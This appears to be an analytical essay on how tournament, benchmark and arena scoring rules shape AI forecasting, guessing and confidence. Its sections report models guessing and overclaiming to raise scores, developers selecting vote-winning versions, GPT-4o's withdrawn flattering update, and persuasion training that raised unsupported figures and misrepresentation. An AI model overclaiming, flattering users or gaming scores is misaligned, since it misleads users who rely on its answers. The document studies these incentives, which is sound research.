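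Bots in the middle of the table have more reason to gamble. For a bot that averages one point per question, the variance would be more than three times the square of its expected total. Metaculus also pays no prizes below $50 in current tournaments, and such a bot would need a lucky run to reach that. Mediocre bots' forecasts are therefore the most likely to contain deliberate exaggeration.

The prize rule also makes first place less valuable. GreeneiBot2 finished 149 points ahead of the runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, which would entitle it to about 6% more money. In a winner-take-all contest, that lead would have won it the whole prize, even though luck alone can change a total like GreeneiBot2's by several hundred points.

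Metaculus also reduces the weight of questions closely related to others in the same tournament. It ranks bots by total instead of average score, because a high average can come from luck on a few questions. In spring 2026, two bots had averages good enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and the other had answered only 137 and finished 21st.

### Whether winning bots extremise

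AI forecasters have become very accurate under these rules. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. It combined each team's forecasts and scored the teams against each other, with a score of zero meaning that they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
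|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots lowered the bot team's score, which was −12.08 with all 274 included.

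These results make heavy exaggeration by the best bots unlikely. A forecaster who reports 90% on questions where the right probability is 80% loses about 4.4 peer points per question on average, almost a quarter of GreeneiBot2's spring average of 18.9. A bot team that exaggerated this much would have needed considerably better information than the professionals to match their score. Smaller exaggerations could still go unnoticed, particularly because combining ten forecasts tends to cancel out extreme individual ones.

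In the spring comparison, the professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions but were only slightly ahead on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This would happen if the professionals gave more extreme probabilities, gaining a little when right and losing a lot when wrong. It would also happen if the bots were better on a few unusual questions, so it is only weak evidence that the bots were more cautious.

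Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2 combines the results of several runs, and that nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot, takes the median of forecasts from several models. These short descriptions mention no step that pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, but they may leave details out, so they don't settle the question. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare the probabilities a model produces with those its developer submits and check which are closer to the observed frequencies.

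Incentives may differ where bots compete only for rank. In the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for human forecasters, bots can compete but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in August 2026 that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A developer who wants to advertise a first-place finish gains much less from second place, and so has more reason to gamble than a developer competing for a share of the prize money.

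## How benchmark grading rewards guessing

Benchmarks rank AI systems much as contests rank forecasters, but most don't require probabilities. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why language models still "hallucinate", or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

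### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer the same 60 correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess is right a quarter of the time. One guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and scores 70. The other answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. The guesser leads by 10 points with no more knowledge, and its 30 wrong answers don't appear in the score. A lead of that size could easily decide a ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in October that the top three on the exam HLE-Diamond scored 68%, 64% and 60%.

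If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday is right only about once in 365 tries, but its average score is still higher than a blank's. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

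The errors behind such guesses begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to abstain on those, but they argue that it often doesn't, because developers judge models mainly by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining.

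That last step is an inference. Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing raises a model's expected score under this grading, but they didn't retrain a model under different grading to see whether it guessed less.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including the science exam GPQA, the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Even under its grading guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains some invented facts.

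Guessing does less harm on some of these benchmarks than on others. SWE-bench runs a proposed code change against a set of tests, and a programmer can do the same, so a failed attempt wastes time but rarely misleads anyone. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly says that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work.

### Confidence targets

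Kalai and colleagues propose telling the system, in the test's instructions, how sure it has to be before it answers. If this confidence target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Applied to the two systems above, the rule gives these scores:

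| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Guesser's score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

At 75%, the guesser's 30 wrong answers cost it 90 points. (The paper prints the penalty at this target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The rule also penalizes systems that misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose a system estimates that each of its answers is 80% likely to be right, but only 60% of them are. With a target of 75%, its expected gain is 0.2 points per answer, but it loses 0.6 on average. However, the rule only tests whether confidence is above the target, so unlike the quadratic rule, it gives a system no reason to distinguish a 76% answer from a 99% one.

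The SAT and GRE exams in the United States used to penalize wrong answers, and so did earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the confidence target in the test's instructions. If the penalty is not stated, a model that answers freely will score best when the penalty is small and a cautious one will score best when it is large, so no model is best on every test unless it is always right. If the target is stated, a single model can adapt by answering more questions when the target is 50% than when it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration" and say that existing models may or may not have it.

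They also want established benchmarks to include the targets, because one separate test of honesty can easily have too little weight to change a ranking. Suppose a ranking averages ten tests like the one above, nine with ordinary grading and one with a 75% target. The guesser would average 61 and the abstainer 60.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

Two months after that paper, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience*, a test that does penalise wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 hard questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models can't search for the answers. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

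The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't include that figure. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure would leave out many answers that would have raised its score.

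A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. In the 100-question example, the guesser's rate is 100% and the abstainer's is 0%. A system that got 98 questions right and 2 wrong would also have a rate of 100%, because it never abstained, even though only 2% of its answers were wrong.

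The table shows results from October and November 2026 on a revised version of the test with 3,000 questions. The hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and the last column gives the model's score on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index.

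| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 50 |

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often some of these models answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the Omniscience Index, which implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, so about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 58% of the questions right, about one in 14 answers was wrong, and for Argon, which got 48% right, about one in 24.

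The rate is sensitive to the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis revised the test by removing some questions, adding others and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may have accounted for a larger share of Argon's wrong answers, because a model that seldom guesses gives few wrong answers.

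The results on the original test also show how much the scores depend on the penalty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but their index scores were 42 and 43. GPT-6 Astra attempted many questions that Argon left unanswered, and its extra right answers only slightly outnumbered its extra wrong ones. If each wrong answer had subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Argon would have scored about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would have won by 13 points. Both models might have answered differently under another penalty. Still, a buyer who sees only the two nearly equal scores can't tell that Argon suits high-stakes work much better.

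### Guessing and overall rank

Models with low hallucination rates do not consistently rank high or low overall in the late-2026 figures. Carbon's overall score is close to those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which guess about five times as often when they don't know the answer. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest overall score of the six models. Jackson and colleagues also found no consistent pattern among the 2025 models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, while Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score, 4.8, despite slightly lower accuracy. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

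A low rate on its own is easy to get. In September 2026, before the test changed, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%.

The overall ranking does give some weight to restraint. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the Intelligence Index. One of them, AA-Omniscience, counts for 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. In the 100-question example, the guesser would earn 7 index points from this test and the abstainer 11, even though accuracy has twice the weight.

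The scoring rules listed for the other eight tests mention no credit for abstaining, and several are pass or fail. If abstaining also lowered a system's score by 10 points on each of these eight tests, the system would lose 8.5 index points, more than the 4 it gained on AA-Omniscience. So one influential ranking now includes a penalty for guessing, but its other tests still don't follow Kalai and colleagues' main proposal, which is to put explicit targets into the established tests.

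Even so, the penalty probably decided first place in October. Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, and its lower hallucination rate was worth about 2 points. Here the ranking rewarded a system for admitting ignorance. By 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon had all passed Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

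Developers don't seem to be moving steadily toward either more or less guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than its predecessor while scoring 5 points higher overall, and Carbon guessed more often than Argon while scoring 9 points higher. Carbon's knowledge was also much better, so its Omniscience Index still rose from 46 to 54.

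### Do buyers notice?

Sellers and journalists now treat a low hallucination rate as worth advertising. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put Carbon's rate in the headline. Fortune reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed later the same day. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. The two figures almost certainly use different definitions. For instance, one might be a share of all claims and the other a share of the questions the model can't answer. A buyer who compared one company's 4% with another's 50% could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

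It is much less clear whether buyers act on these numbers. Google initially offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so their early sales couldn't show how the wider market values restraint. Sales would be hard to interpret in any case, because the models also differ in ability and price. Running one Intelligence Index task cost $7.76 with Carbon at standard prices and $26.54 with the top-ranked Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

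There are some signs that heavy users notice hallucinations. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), describes developers who complained within hours of GPT-6.2 Astra's release that it was unstable, communicated poorly and hallucinated more. These were first impressions from a vocal group, and they don't show that developers stopped using the model.

### Would users leave a system that abstains?

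In an essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, accepts that confidence targets would reduce hallucinations. But he argues that most users, who are used to getting a confident answer to almost any question, would soon give up on a chatbot that declined to answer even 30% of the time. Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* that Xing also expected the extra work of estimating uncertainty to raise costs, so AI companies would have little reason to fix the problem.

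The objection is strongest for casual questions, where a wrong answer does little harm, and weaker where mistakes are serious. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the user does better with a system that abstains below 75% confidence. Someone settling an argument about a film may want a guess at 30%, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want nothing below 99%. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users.

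A company can also adjust how often its system abstains, if the system responds properly to a stated target. It could set a low target for casual chat and a high one for medical work, or let users choose. A system that isn't sure enough to give a full answer can also ask a question or leave out a doubtful detail instead of saying "I don't know". In Kalai and colleagues' example, the system's confidence in "sometime in autumn" may be well above the target when its confidence in "September 30" is far below it.

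Xing's 30% also depends on the set of questions. On AA-Omniscience, which consists of expert questions that models have to answer from memory, Argon gave no answer or only a partial one to about half of the questions, and Carbon to about 37%. A chatbot that can search the web and mostly handles easier requests would presumably abstain much less often at the same target.

Carbon is some evidence against the argument from cost. At standard prices, it cost about 23% less per Intelligence Index task than Claude Opus 5.5, while scoring slightly higher and guessing far less. But prices include whatever margin a company chooses, so nobody outside Google can tell from them what it costs to make Carbon guess less.

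The evidence for the central claim, that users would leave, is indirect. Gaertig and Simmons found that people were willing to follow advice that came with a stated uncertainty, but the advisers in their study still gave a forecast. "I don't know" gives the user nothing to follow, so it may well be less popular than "57%". A chatbot company could test whether users would leave by randomly assigning them to different confidence targets and comparing how many still subscribed several months later. A test lasting only a few days would favour guessing, because users would not yet have discovered many of the wrong answers.

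## What arena votes reward, and what training on approval does

Arena, the best-known site where people compare pairs of AI answers and vote on them, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena before it took its current name in January 2026. Arena reports that its users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The votes determine a model's public rank, and developers can also use them to make their next model more popular.

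### How votes become ratings

Arena rates models with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. For two models A and B,

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. A computer calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A model therefore gains more by beating strong opponents than weak ones, and the formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly if they are linked through other opponents.

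The formula does not factor in whether the winning answer was true. In the shipment example, a voter who preferred "Yes, it will" to "Probably, about 70%" would give the first system a full win, and that win would stand even if the shipment was delayed on Friday.

### What style control removes

Voters may also like an answer for its layout. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which adds the differences between the two answers' length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula:

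log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + g₁ × difference in length + g₂ × difference in bold text + …

The computer estimates the strengths and the style effects (the g's) together. If voters tend to favour bold text whichever model writes it, g₂ is positive, and models that use a lot of bold lose some of their rating.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after they accounted for which two models were competing and four other kinds of formatting. Between equally strong models, that means a 54% chance of winning instead of 50%, a difference of about 30 rating points. The 19% figure fell to 11% when they also accounted for length and language,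 because longer answers tend to contain more bold text.

Controlling for formatting moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd place to 24th. It's not clear that the new order is better, since strong models may also organise their answers well. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 after also controlling for length and language. On all seven capability measures they checked, controlling for formatting lowered the correlation slightly, though each difference could have been due to chance. They recommend publishing both the raw and the controlled rankings.

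Style control also leaves most of the effect of confident wording in the ratings. "Yes, it will" and "Probably, about 70%" have the same formatting and nearly the same length, so a preference for the first would still count toward the model's measured strength.

### Confidence, caution and errors in the votes

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*. They took 10,000 English Chatbot Arena conversations from June to August 2024 and had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of various traits. They then compared those judgements with the votes.

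| Trait of the answer | Association with votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

The score is

share of pairs that differ in the trait × (2 × share of those pairs won by the answer with more of it − 1)

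A score of +0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55% of the time if every pair differed in confidence, or 60% of the differing pairs if only half did. So voters tended to choose confident answers and avoid doubtful ones, but the effect across all votes was modest.

A rare trait can have a score near zero even if it strongly affects votes. Suppose one answer refuses in 6% of pairs and loses 90% of those votes. The score would be about −0.05, the same as in the table. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that refusals don't strongly distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, but that could also be true of a behaviour that voters rarely see and usually vote against when they do.

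These results don't show that voters reward unjustified confidence. A model that knows the subject may give answers that are both more confident and more accurate, and Findeis and colleagues measured each trait separately. The votes favoured answers that the AI judge considered correct about as strongly as they favoured confident ones. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) similarly found that arena users valued accuracy, along with clarity, thoroughness and conciseness. The two studies had conflicting findings on conciseness, so the results may depend heavily on the method.

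In July 2026, Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. AI agents searched the web for evidence and estimated the chance that each claim was true. In ordinary text conversations, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true, which leaves roughly two false claims for every three answers.

Across models, popularity and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Nearly all companies' models became more popular over time, but only OpenAI's steadily became more accurate. The positive correlation is evidence against the idea that voters prefer falsehoods, but the trends over time suggest that a company can climb the ranking for a long time without making fewer false claims.

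Users can now choose a ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. In the factual part, an answer without checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one, though it may still lose the vote. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that a factual weight of 100% would favour answers that say nothing. The published scoring rules give no credit for stating a doubtful claim with the right amount of doubt.

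No published analysis of arena votes seems to separate confidence from accuracy. An analysis could do this by adding both to the Bradley-Terry formula, as style control does with length and bold text. Arena already has the votes and the accuracy estimates, so it would only need to label how confident each answer sounds. An experiment would be better. Researchers could show voters the same answer with different wording, telling some voters whether it was right before they see it and others afterward. These studies also don't test whether voters lean toward unusual answers, as Hörner and Onuchic's honest equilibrium requires.

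### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer that can test many versions of a model and release the most popular one doesn't need to know why voters prefer it. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were doing this on Chatbot Arena. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena.

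Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces the optimizer's curse, and Singh and colleagues simulated how large the gain might be. Their paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. The first would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes arrived.

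A rough calculation supports the site's claim about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes each, evenly matched models have a standard error of about 6 rating points, so the top scorer among 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes each, the top scorer among 27 would be rated about 22 points too high, which would still be enough to pass close rivals.

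Singh's team also ran two tests on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that could keep only the better score would have gained in both cases, but one pair per test is too few to estimate the average gain reliably.

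Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding a version voters really prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing. Whether users benefit depends on why voters prefer that version. If they favour confident wording, a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find one that uses it, and new voters will like it too.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the arena differed considerably from the public one. The arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Findeis and colleagues compared answers from the two versions, the arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair, used more bold and italics, and sounded more enthusiastic. It was only very slightly less likely to admit uncertainty (a score of −0.03). Optimising for votes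 therefore seems to have changed this model's style much more than how often it admitted uncertainty.

The site has since tightened some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking scores as "preliminary" when a model had been tested anonymously before release, and it keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under the April 2026 rules, a company that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But Arena still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Singh's team had asked it to publish every score and strictly limit private tests, such as to three at a time.

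### From votes to training

Votes can also shape a model directly. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges responses to 500 arena-style prompts. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this test involves no human voters, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain in the arena itself.

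Developers often use a reward model to train language models on people's preferences. This program learns to predict which of two answers people would choose, and its scores guide the language model's training. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 the site also began ranking models with reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. Arena's *Multimodal Max* (2026) describes a router that relies on more than 5 million votes to choose automatically which model answers a request. If voters favor confident answers, the effects of that preference could therefore spread well beyond the voters themselves.

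### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

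For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played these people from short biographies, many of which seem to come from films. One was of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model only on the versions that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it had written before them. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict each person's comments.

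The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate above 50% means that training helped.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

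El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts for problems. The table shows the percentage of texts it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
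| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source, so the check flags unsupported claims whether or not they are false. That fits the definition of overclaiming fairly well. In one example, the trained model gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. In a sales example, it said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The populism check flags charged political language, which need not involve overclaiming.

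Eighteen of the 20 rates rose, but the relative increases can sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen's sales win rate also barely changed. The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. With text feedback, the number of posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49, and this version of Qwen also had the largest gain in popularity.

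By contrast, the number of Llama's social media posts with unsupported figures fell from about 80 to 57 with text feedback, while the model won slightly more often than before. A model can therefore become more popular while using fewer unsupported figures, although El and Zou don't establish why Llama did.

The paper's abstract joins some gains to increases from different models or training methods.

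| Figures in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the increase | Increase for the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 5.7% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.2% and 8.5% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% and 16.3% |

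Correct matching more than halves the increase in the sales example but raises the disinformation figure for elections. The "gains" are also percentage points above an even split, not growth in actual sales or votes.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The models again became more popular, but only 13 of the 20 problem rates rose. Misrepresentation and populism increased for both models under both training methods. Disinformation in elections stayed flat on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of problem.

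In a test with real people, 38 participants compared sales descriptions that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after text-feedback training, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience.

The human test doesn't show that participants chose the trained descriptions because of misrepresentation. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would contain any, so nearly all of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The participants also didn't use the products, so they couldn't discover false claims that way. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more about a subject might punish fabrication.

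El and Zou also didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches or on the losing ones. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of each increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training on the model's own writing.

### Flattery and confident wording in reward models

Training on approval has also gone wrong in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Findeis and colleagues cite this as a reason to measure models' manner directly. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. A trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's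 behaviour was slightly off.

Flattery is closer to pandering than to overclaiming, though a model that agrees with a user's mistaken belief does both. The episode also shows the limits of short trials, because people can like each reply on its own and still object to the pattern once they have seen enough of it. OpenAI reversed the update within days of releasing it.

Reward models can favour stated confidence more directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached high or low confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to rate the high-confidence versions higher, whether the answer was good or bad. A language model trained on such rewards can get a higher reward just by stating more confidence. They tested two remedies. One retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other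 adjusted the reward during training, according to whether an answer scored above or below the recent average. Both reduced calibration error in the small models they tested, with little loss in general performance.

When the right answer is known, training can do without a reward model's opinion. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and paid them

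reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.49 if it says 70%, but only 0.40 if it says 100%. With an ordinary reward for correctness, it would expect 0.70 whatever confidence it stated. The new rule still encourages accuracy, because a model that reports its true chance p of being right expects p², which rises with p. In their experiments, this improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

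This method works for mathematics problems and factual questions with reliable answer keys. For much everyday advice, a developer has only the user's approval as evidence. If the user gives a thumbs-up before the outcome is known, the developer can't use it to distinguish a well-founded "definitely" from a lucky guess.

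## AI systems as bidders and as buyers

In an agent marketplace, AI systems can be both buyers and sellers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a summary of the indemnification clauses in a contract. It hires another agent that advertises this skill, but the summary is wrong. The hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. The planning agent could have asked beforehand how good the other agent was, but the answer would have helped only if that agent knew its own ability and had a reason to report it honestly.

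### Turning a forecast into a bid

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own performance well enough to bid for work. For each of 93 real programming tasks, six models estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens (the units of text that determine a model's running cost) the attempt would take. The study then compared these forecasts with actual results and used them to simulate auctions.

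| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks passed | Auctions won | Reported profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |

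Gemini and GPT-5.2 passed the same share of tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. Five of the six models underestimated their success rate, and all six underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini was furthest off, forecasting an average of about 1,800 tokens and using about 56,000.

The models didn't choose their own bids. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid from the forecasts, assuming that the winner receives its payment only if it succeeds and owes $2 if it fails. The lowest payment at which a model expects to break even is then

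bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its stated chance of success. Each auction had one model and no rivals. The simulation drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the reserve price, the model got the job at the reserve price. The bid therefore decides whether a model wins but not how much it receives, so a model does best by bidding its true break-even price.

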